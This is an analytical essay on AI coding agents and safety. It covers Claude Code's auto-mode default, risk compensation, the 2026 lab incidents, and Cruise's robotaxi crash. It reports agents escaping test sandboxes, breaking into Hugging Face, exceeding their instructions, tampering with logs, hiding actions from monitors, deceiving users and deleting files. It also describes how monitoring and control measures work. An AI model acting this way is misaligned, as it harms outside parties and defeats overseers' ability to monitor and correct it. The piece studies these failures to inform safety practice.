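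Jeroen Vonk, a consultant who had chosen auto mode for himself in June, wrote in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the August change was different because "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it." Since August, users have had to change a setting if they want to approve each action, rather than if they want the agent to run unattended. Anthropic also sets the defaults for what the classifier blocks and which model it uses, although users and administrators can add rules and, in recent versions, users can choose a different model. Researchers who have only usage records can no longer treat a session without prompts as a sign that the user trusts the agent.

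This can reasonably be called adaptation, because Anthropic gave the agent more autonomy but also added a check aimed at the failures that had occurred, including mass deletions and the unauthorized use of tokens. If its tester study is roughly right, the typical user let 86% of dangerous commands through, and auto mode lets through 11%. Users would have to face almost eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let through as many as they had, or about five times as many at the 17% miss rate from the real cases. Risk compensation could increase exposure, but Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode produce only about 25% more code changes. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because tired engineers had been turning to bypass mode, so for them it was clearly a step toward caution.

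The first argument for normalization is that the new default mostly reaches people who never chose a setting and so were still getting prompts. Anthropic's earlier engineering post said that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise bypass permissions, and that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Someone who had saved bypass mode as a default could decline the one-time question and keep using it. Anthropic had seen users approve nearly everything and responded by no longer asking them, which looks a little like NASA's engineers widening the range of damage they considered normal. Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default* quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying he "couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts".

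Auto mode also weakens another check, Claude's habit of stopping to ask for clarification. Anthropic praised this habit in its February study, which found that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the current documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without such questions. The classifier can stop a dangerous command, but it doesn't ask users what they meant, and misjudging this is its most common known mistake.

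Adaptation seems to describe Anthropic's behavior better than normalization does, because the classifier is a real safeguard and NASA had added nothing comparable. Users' behavior is closer to normalization. Broad allow-rules were spreading before the default changed, and the surveys contain no evidence that people who loosened their settings added protections to match. Publicity seems to have had little influence on either process. When Anthropic explained auto mode, it cited its internal log and its users' tiredness with permission prompts, and did not mention PocketOS or Replit.

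Since August, Anthropic has mostly extended auto mode. But organizations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data, still start in manual mode. Automated runs that developers launch from their own programs also start in manual mode, although some could previously start in auto mode. Claude Code refuses an action if the classifier's server returns no verdict on it.

It is still unclear whether the new default has reduced serious losses. The mass file deletion that a Reddit user reported in September is only one case, so it can't show whether such losses became more or less common. The figures in Anthropic's article all predate the change. Enterprise customers got the default weeks after Team customers, so Anthropic could compare the two groups over that period, counting serious harms per thousand sessions and how many people switched back to manual mode.

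Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves. To follow this advice, a developer has to recognize that a task is risky and switch permission modes before it starts, but Crane thought his agent was doing routine work in staging.

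## Checkpoints, undo and sandboxes: whether safeguards invite more risk

Permission prompts and auto mode's classifier work by stopping harmful actions before they happen. Other safeguards let the agent act but limit the damage from its mistakes. They make it safer to leave an agent alone, so people may do so more often, or with more valuable things at risk. If people do this enough, these safeguards could fail to reduce harm or even increase it.

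### What each safeguard can reverse or contain

Claude Code saves checkpoints of a project's files as it works, and the user can rewind to an earlier one. According to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding reverses only the changes Claude makes with its file-editing tools, not those made by shell commands. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, a guide for developers who build their own agents on the same software, lists three covered tools, for writing files, editing files and editing notebooks. The mass file deletion that a Reddit user reported in September almost certainly came from a command, so rewinding would probably not have restored the files.

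Version control software, usually Git, keeps every version of a project that the developer has committed, or deliberately recorded. It can restore a committed file no matter how the agent deleted it. Databases need their own protection. If the developer with the online shop restores last night's backup, she recovers the deleted orders but loses the ones customers have placed since. If her database logs every change, she can restore it to the minute before the deletion and lose much less.

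| Safeguard | What it can reverse or contain | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint in Claude Code | Edits to files made with Claude's editing tools | Changes made by shell commands, databases, outside services |
| Version control | Any change to committed files | Work nobody committed; the history itself, if the agent can delete every copy |
| Database backup or rollback | Deleted or altered records | Records added since the restore point; everything, if the agent can delete the backups |
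| Sandbox | Damage to anything outside its limits | Damage inside it, and anything the agent does through connections it allows |

Checkpoints, undo and sandboxes can't recall an email or reverse a payment or a change in another company's system. Replit's rollback restored Lemkin's records, but a rollback could not have recovered the half hour Robb's buyer spent driving. A sandbox can prevent such actions by blocking the connection they need, but this also blocks legitimate work that needs it.

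Most agent errors are much milder. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or objected to what the agent had done. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% involved easily reversed damage, and just 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. Nine of those 11 affected the wider project or something outside it. In one case, an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. A language model assigned the severity labels and agreed with human experts only 64% of the time, so the count of 11 is very rough.

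By these figures, about 99% of the episodes that damaged a system were easy to reverse, but they may account for a much smaller share of the harm. If each easily reversed episode cost $20 and each of the other 11 cost $5,000, the 11 would account for two thirds of the total. A safeguard that fixes nearly every accident a user sees can therefore still leave most of the expected loss.

### Peltzman's offset and Wilde's fixed level of risk

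Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity feel safer. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous with a 1975 study of the first US car safety regulations, which required seat belts and other devices from 1966. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident about, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate." He argued that drivers who felt protected drove less carefully.

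Peltzman's critics disputed his numbers. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to other research in which belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the benefit of the devices seemed to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman has since called his paper "a primitive piece of work", in Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He maintains that critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response in each case.

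The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis, that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior until they return to it. Under this theory, safer equipment has no lasting effect on safety unless it also changes the target. For agents, the theory predicts that a developer who gains a checkpoint will loosen her settings until she expects to lose as much as before.

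O'Neill and Williams, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, reject Wilde's theory in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*. They ask how millions of drivers could sense a national accident rate and steer it back to a fixed target. Wilde had cited US road deaths per inhabitant, which showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987. O'Neill and Williams reply that the rate fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% after that. Wilde could answer that the target had dropped, but if researchers can infer the target only from the number of deaths, no number of deaths could refute the theory.

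O'Neill and Williams do accept that people sometimes compensate. They expect drivers to compensate for safeguards they can feel while driving, such as better brakes, but not for ones like airbags, which do nothing until a crash.

### Anti-lock brakes in Munich and Ohio

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a test of Wilde's theory in Munich. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, so that careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied how the drivers behaved in 1985 and 1986.

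The two groups had about the same overall crash rate but different types of crashes. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated. For example, some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated how safe they were in certain conditions.

This is probably the best evidence for Wilde, because his theory had predicted that the brakes would not reduce accidents. But equal crash rates don't prove that the drivers exactly canceled the benefit. The brakes may have helped by an amount too small to detect among a limited number of taxis, or they may help less on real streets than in tests. TRL, a British transport research organization, found more accidents among older people who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even those who knew about the system. One explanation it considered was that younger men may be better able to press the pedal hard enough.

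Later US evidence is mixed. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes an earlier closed-course experiment with 80 drivers. Those who heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practiced hard braking with them drove faster, but those who only heard about the benefits did not drive significantly faster than people with ordinary brakes.

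Mazzae and colleagues then measured speeds on ordinary roads, using cameras and laser speed guns on overpasses above four Ohio highways. They recorded nearly 10,000 license plates and looked up which cars had anti-lock brakes. These cars were slightly faster at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that drivers were not adapting to the brakes in the real world. That seems too strong, because measuring speed would not have shown whether drivers followed other vehicles more closely. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) found that taxis with anti-lock brakes did follow more closely, but found no link between the brakes and speed.

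Some drivers may have taken no extra risk with anti-lock brakes simply because they didn't know their car had them. In a US telephone survey, about 18% of drivers did not know whether their own car had anti-lock brakes.

### Deaths inside and outside the car

Seat belts allow a cleaner test, because a driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians. If belts make people drive less carefully, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die as more drivers buckle up. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked for this pattern in data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997. Because states passed their belt laws in different years, the researchers could separate a law's effect from national trends.

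People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so simply comparing belt use with deaths would be misleading. Cohen and Einav therefore used seat belt laws to isolate changes in belt use that drivers had not chosen in response to danger. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. They found no significant effect on deaths among people outside the car, and showed that earlier findings that belted drivers take more risks disappeared after correcting for drivers' choices.

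*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. Most of the estimated effects on deaths outside cars were again close to zero. When the researchers gave more weight to populous states, however, three of four estimates linked a switch to stricter enforcement with more deaths outside cars, as would be expected if belted drivers took more risks.

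Even so, risk compensation would have had to be very large to cancel the benefit. In the period Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died each year. A 5% fall in deaths inside cars would save 1,750 lives, so deaths outside would have to rise by 35% to offset that. The figure for people inside cars already includes any deaths caused by more careless driving.

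People stand closer to someone wearing a face mask. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect and compared it with the mask's protection. Experimenters, some of them masked, asked more than 4,500 pedestrians in Paris for directions, and the pedestrians stood between 1 and 4 centimeters closer to the masked ones. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 people, the distance shrank by 12 to 18%, and people moved closer mainly if they thought the mask made infection less likely. The researchers calculated that even if a mask only halved the risk and people came 15 centimeters closer because of it, the mask would still reduce the risk overall.

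Peltzman's weaker idea fits this evidence better than Wilde's. People sometimes offset part of a safeguard's benefit by taking more risk, especially if they notice the safeguard and believe in it, but there is little reason to think they generally return to a fixed level of risk. This suggests compensation will depend on the kind of safeguard an agent has. A rewind button is like better brakes, since the user can see it and learn to rely on it. Railway's 48-hour delay before it permanently deletes a volume is more like an airbag. Many customers won't know about it until they need it, so it should change their behavior less.

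### How much extra use cancels a safeguard

If a safeguard removes a share *s* of the expected harm per task and use grows by a factor *m*, total harm becomes *m*(1 − *s*) times what it was. It falls only if

*m*(1 − *s*) < 1.

In an example with invented figures, a checkpoint removes 90% of reversible harm, and reversible harm is 60% of all expected harm. The checkpoint then removes 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the total and leaves 46%. Total harm rises if the user runs more than about 2.2 (1/0.46) times as many risky tasks. It is 8% lower than before the checkpoint if she runs twice as many, and 38% higher if she runs three times as many.

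A better checkpoint would raise this limit only a little. Even if it reversed all the reversible harm, 40% of the total would remain, and use could grow by a factor of 2.5 before total harm rose. Extending protection to messages and payments would raise the limit more.

The kind of harm can also change in ways the total doesn't show. When use doubles, total harm is 8% lower, but the harm that the checkpoint can't reverse doubles. The user would see far fewer lost files but twice as many messages that she can't take back.

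The rule assumes that the user supervises each task as carefully as before. If she reviews less and each task becomes *r* times as harmful as a result, total harm falls only if *m* × *r* × (1 − *s*) is below 1. In this example, 50% more tasks and 50% more harm per task give 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.46, or about 1.04, so total harm rises slightly, though it would still fall if only one of the two increased.

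### Do agent users take more risk when they can undo?

The developer surveys described earlier offer only indirect evidence of whether safeguards change behavior, because neither followed people as they gained one. Most developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they would let an agent do more in an isolated environment, as risk compensation would predict, but Wu and colleagues found no significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards. People may say they would be less cautious in a sandbox but behave much the same with or without one.

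Usage logs could mislead researchers, as early seat belt data did. Developers are more likely to save a checkpoint before risky work, so sessions with checkpoints may contain more damage even if checkpoints don't make people less careful. Improvements in agents would further complicate the comparison. Tang and colleagues found that developers had to correct agents less and less often per message between February 2025 and April 2026.

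Longer runs and more output under auto mode don't show whether safeguards lead users to take more risks, either. If an agent used to stop ten times for approval and now works straight through, its runs become longer even when the task and the agent's access are the same. The 25% increase in business customers' code changes may only mean that they spent less time waiting at prompts. The extra changes could be corrections to a help page or alterations to a production database, and both are counted the same way. Auto mode also can't restore anything, so people might respond to it differently than to an undo button.

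A better test would adapt Cohen and Einav's method. They studied pedestrians because seat belts could not protect them directly. The equivalent for checkpoints is harm they cannot undo, such as mistaken emails and payments. A vendor could give checkpoints to a randomly chosen half of its accounts and count these errors in both halves. If the accounts with checkpoints had more of these errors, their users must have changed how they used the agent. Dividing the errors by the number of tasks would then show whether users had delegated more work or become less careful with each task.

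The low rate of lasting damage in Tang and colleagues' data depended partly on developers paying attention. In 91.5% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected; in 3%, it corrected itself unprompted. Tang and colleagues warn that this protection is unlikely to last as agents work for longer in the background. If checkpoints lead developers to stop watching, some errors they would have caught in the conversation could reach a live system.

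### When more delegation is the benefit

One reply is that people add safeguards to agents partly so that they can delegate more. A checkpoint that led to more use would then be serving its purpose, even if total harm went up.

The earlier figures show how this can be reasonable. Suppose each task is worth $5 to the developer and carries $2 of expected harm, and she runs 100 tasks a month. Her net gain is $300 a month. The checkpoint then cuts the expected harm to $0.92 per task, and she triples her use. Her expected monthly losses rise from $200 to $276, but her net gain rises from $300 to $1,224.

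A developer who uses checkpoints has to know what they cover. If she thinks that rewinding undoes everything, she may give the agent tasks that she would otherwise have kept for herself. The Railway customer who expected the company to recover a wiped database, as it had recovered PocketOS's, likewise didn't know what was covered.

The harm also has to fall mostly on her. In the example, the harm that the checkpoint cannot reverse triples from $80 to $240 a month, and much of it may fall on customers who receive a wrong message or charge. Like Peltzman's pedestrians, these customers are exposed to more of her activity, and her safeguard does not protect them. Insurers call a related problem moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else bears part of the loss.

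She could avoid most of this by expanding only the work that the checkpoint covers. If the 200 extra tasks are file edits that can't cause irreversible harm, and each carries the same $0.12 of remaining reversible harm as the original tasks, her total expected harm is $116 a month. This is 42% less than before the checkpoint, even with three times as many tasks.

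## Agent break-ins during testing, summer 2026: failures that led to pauses

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the sandboxes meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The break-in harmed people who had never delegated anything to those agents. OpenAI later halted parts of its own training twice, and Anthropic halted some testing and training after similar incidents. Lemkin, by contrast, was using Replit again two days after its agent deleted his database.

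### Who bore the damage

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the damage. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Before that, they had taken over an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents affected Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

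Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. *AI agents are going rogue*, from Tom's Guide, summarizes similar incidents at other laboratories.

| Company running the model | Outsiders affected | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and four other services | Misaligned models, and fewer safeguards in testing than in its products |
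| Anthropic | Three organizations | A misconfigured test environment, weak operational security and faults in the models |
| Meta | One unnamed company, whose internal systems the model changed | A misconfiguration by a testing firm |
| Google | Three companies | A configuration problem that put the model online |

Irregular, an outside testing firm, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Meta stressed that its model had not escaped from a sandbox. Anthropic accepted more of the blame, calling its incidents "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

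By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Some agents had only left messages on public wiki pages, so not every notification involved a break-in. Some incidents were months old when OpenAI found them. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that a research model spent test cryptocurrency from someone else's account on June 26 and that OpenAI discovered this on September 25. The coins had no real value. Readers following the news that autumn could easily have thought failures were multiplying, when OpenAI was partly working through a backlog of older incidents.

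### Warnings that did not stop the tests

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent go online without permission and use a message board that agents had improvised inside the company's software. On July 4, heavy agent activity took that software down. The security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the software, and then the hacking tests resumed. Agents had rebuilt the message board by July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later.

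This resembles NASA's handling of O-ring damage, which its engineers studied and decided to accept. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or why it mattered. They responded to the wrong failure, repairing the software without addressing the agents' behavior.

OpenAI had systems that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident by studying the same kinds of behavior. Some agents also went beyond their instructions in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had no purpose-built system for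 watching them live.

The evidence about these early warnings comes from OpenAI alone. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had requested the investigation and limited it to July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026). So the investigators could check what the agents did that week, but not how OpenAI had handled the warnings in May and June.

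### When the pauses began and ended

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this pause lasted two weeks and covered the company's latest models intended for deployment. Anthropic made its own halts public on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

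| What stopped | Condition for restarting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Stronger research security and wider monitoring | Ended after two weeks, by August 18 |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Evidence from smaller runs that the models behaved | Still on hold on August 26 |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | No internet access, and repairs to the weaknesses that test attacks exposed | Ended October 1 |
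| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | – | Scrapped, announced September 28 |
| Anthropic: its own tests of unreleased models | New safety measures | Ended by August 31 |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Manual review or a new classifier | Mostly ended by August 31 |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | New rules for testers | Accounts conflict |

ITPro reports that Anthropic was lifting the pause, while Gizmodo reports that the same post gave no end date. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had reopened its remaining training environments by December. Gizmodo adds that in early April Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work, so that decision was not a response to the July news.

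Embarrassment over its agents' behavior on government websites probably did not prompt OpenAI's September training pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. But OpenAI later said that training resumed on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which puts the start at September 20, five days before the disclosure. OpenAI also gave a different trigger, a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company may have stopped some work first and widened the halt later.

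OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the condition. It had teams of agents attack its own sandboxes, and some escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and then resumed training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

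### A new customer agent in the middle of a pause

On September 29, with the September pause still in force, OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working after the user leaves the conversation. According to *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can act through email, text messages and Slack, and can pass work to other agents. Users can require a Dot to ask before taking certain actions. Dots went first to subscribers on some of the more expensive plans, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a product for "billions of people someday".

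Other companies were also expanding what agents could do for customers. Meta announced Muse in September, a month after confirming that one of its models had breached another company. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code two weeks after disclosing its own incidents.

OpenAI became more careful about which model its customers got, but it still let that model do more on its own. It scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI's executives reassured users that Dots would run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better behaved. GPT-6 Astra's possible hacking ability had been one of OpenAI's reasons for slowing down in August.

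OpenAI can reasonably answer the charge of inconsistency by noting that the agents in the July tests lacked protections its customers' agents have. When it repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also stresses that models in development may not have finished their safety training. It makes sense to pause an experimental agent while still selling a released one if the experimental agent is much more dangerous.

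How reassuring this is depends on how much people use the released agent. If one research run in 1,000 attacked something it shouldn't, 10,000 runs would produce about 10 attacks. If the product's protections cut that rate to one in 100,000, 10 million customer sessions would still produce about 100. The real number for customers is probably much lower, because few of them ask an agent to break into software. But the protections are aimed mainly at misconduct, and customers can also lose data by accident. On July 10, during the Hugging Face attack, an agent in the high-autonomy Ultra mode of OpenAI's Codex reportedly deleted most of the files in the investor Matt Shumer's home directory while tidying up. The AI Incident Database includes the case in *AI agent system users*, based on Shumer's report.

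### Why the laboratories stopped

Harm to outsiders seems to have prolonged OpenAI's restrictions. After the July 4 outage, which hurt only OpenAI, the company made repairs and resumed the tests within days. When the same kind of agents broke into another company, restrictions lasted for weeks. Both incidents involved the same company, software and tests, so comparing them is more useful than comparing OpenAI with a lone developer. But outside harm can't be the whole explanation. Google's and Meta's models also got into other companies' systems, and Tom's Guide mentions no pause at either. OpenAI's broadest halt, in September, followed an incident it said it had contained.

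Pressure from officials came too late to cause the first halt, since OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on July 19, before the public knew whose agents were responsible. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down or suspend their models. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who supports the bill, says it followed the break-in. Lawmakers' demands may have made the later pauses longer or more public. President Trump, by contrast, said that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes".

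OpenAI had nobody else to blame, which may have mattered more. It had trained the models, designed the sandboxes, chosen the safeguards and started the tests. After the PocketOS incident, observers could divide the blame among the model, Cursor, Railway and Crane, and Meta could blame Irregular. Anthropic doesn't fit this explanation, because it could also have blamed Irregular but paused anyway.

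OpenAI gave the models' growing capability as a separate reason for the pause. By August it thought Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety rules. Altman told TIME that the pause was not about a single incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes safety experts who think the July models may already have crossed a line at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause. The developer with the online shop is not bound by any such policy. But capability alone would also have been a reason not to let Astra work unattended for customers.

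The laboratories were also unusual because they were using their own agents. OpenAI could read the logs to see exactly what had gone wrong, and it could end thousands of runs with one decision, whereas its customers would have had to decide separately. Almost none of those customers had seen their own agent attack anyone. I expect these differences to matter a lot, but four companies are too few to separate their effect from the other explanations.

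### The case that the pauses were adaptation

A critic could say that OpenAI paused only long enough to adapt, and that the failures didn't deter it. Its two halts to reinforcement learning lasted about 25 days in total, and eWeek pointed out that the first was "narrower than the word implies", since smaller training runs continued. OpenAI used the time to install safeguards and then resumed training.

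Most of the measures that remained after October 1 support the critic. OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitors raise their most serious alarm, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Its accounts don't mention a return to having a person approve each action.

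But OpenAI also removed the internet access that its research agents had used to reach other companies. This is deterrence because it lastingly limits what the agents can do, even though training continues. Likewise, a developer who permanently revokes her agent's production password has been deterred, even if she soon starts using the agent again.

OpenAI's standard also seems to have tightened, the opposite of NASA's drift. In early July it responded to an outage with repairs and a quick restart, but in September it halted work on its most capable models after a contained incident. OpenAI says it expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. It would be a good sign if later pauses came sooner and fixed more, but they could also become a routine that nobody learns much from.

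### No sign that users changed their settings

No published figures show ordinary users or business customers reducing their agents' autonomy after the break-ins. The closest evidence is the survey Wu and colleagues ran in August and September, when the news was recent, but they asked about incidents too broadly to learn much about the effect of the Hugging Face incident.

Tom's Guide advised readers to disconnect accounts their agents didn't need and to require approval for purchases, messages and file changes. Its writer, who uses agents regularly, also told readers not to give them up. The advice is sound, but the article doesn't show that anyone followed it.

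Many customers had fair reason not to change anything. The failures happened in tests of hacking ability, with weaker protections, and OpenAI reported no effect on customer data. Someone whose agent only sorts a calendar learned little about their own risk. The news was more relevant to people who store passwords and tokens where others can find them, because OpenAI's agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials their owners had left exposed on the internet. Hugging Face could report how many users replaced their tokens in the weeks after July 16. OpenAI could report how many Codex users stopped using full-access mode after July 21, and what share of Dots owners require confirmation before an action.

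### What METR's database counts

The public record of such behavior is uneven. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases involved both.

| Source of the incidents | Number |
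|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic's reports, which may be because Anthropic publishes more, not because its models misbehave more. A company that disclosed nothing would appear to have no problems. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. It also included only the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. An Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave each incident its exact score, although seven of the cases came from Anthropic's report on that model.

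METR's database counts only deliberate acts, so it leaves out ordinary mistakes. Yue's agent would probably not qualify, since it seems to have lost her instruction. METR also doesn't score what people did after an incident, so the database can show how agents fail but not whether anyone became more careful. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looks for incidents in open sources instead of relying on laboratories' disclosures. This should catch more failures in real use, but only those that somebody made public.

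In June, METR wrote that no agent in its database had taken effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the July agents tried to tamper with logs. In October, METR and Redwood announced weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

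## Cruise and Tesla: what followed crashes under driver automation

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could halt its own tests with one decision, while its customers each had to decide for themselves. Driver automation has a longer record of both kinds of decision. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless robotaxis, which required state permits. Tesla sells cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. It also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which needs supervision too.

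### Twenty feet at up to seven miles an hour

At about 9:30 pm on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She was seriously injured.

Cruise later published the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. The software had tracked the woman correctly before the collision but then classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The software also failed to recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane. California had already stopped Cruise from operating without human drivers by the time the company changed the software and filed a recall in November, so this was not a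 simple case of adaptation.

### What Cruise told the regulator

On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for its public service. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among the grounds. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), Cruise met with officials the day after the crash and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023).

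Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors. The firm found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise staff had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but internet problems probably interfered with the video in three meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in those meetings.

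In a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel represents both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM. Cruise later faced a $500,000 fine for "lying about" the dragging, in the words of a headline in ABC7's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

The effect of the crash is hard to separate from that of the disclosures. The DMV knew about the collision on October 3 and left the permits in place. It then learned both that the car had dragged the woman and that Cruise had not mentioned it, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. The order gives the dragging and the omission as separate grounds. The dragging suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely around an injured pedestrian, and the omission made it harder for the DMV to judge the cars' safety.

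Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "direct result" of a self-inflicted wound, mainly blaming Cruise's disclosures. The disclosures were also the easier problem for Cruise to fix, because a company can replace the people who handled a meeting faster than it can prove that its cars are safe. Nine people left in December, and the chief executive had also left by the time the report came out. The dragging alone might well have led to a suspension, though perhaps a shorter one.

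Cruise went further than the order required. *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023) reports that within days the company grounded its driverless cars everywhere to "earn public trust". Its service had also reached Austin, Houston and Phoenix, where California's DMV has no authority. Cruise later paused supervised and manual driving too. It was deterred, at least for a time, and its response resembles the AI laboratories' pauses.

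### Why GM stopped paying for robotaxis

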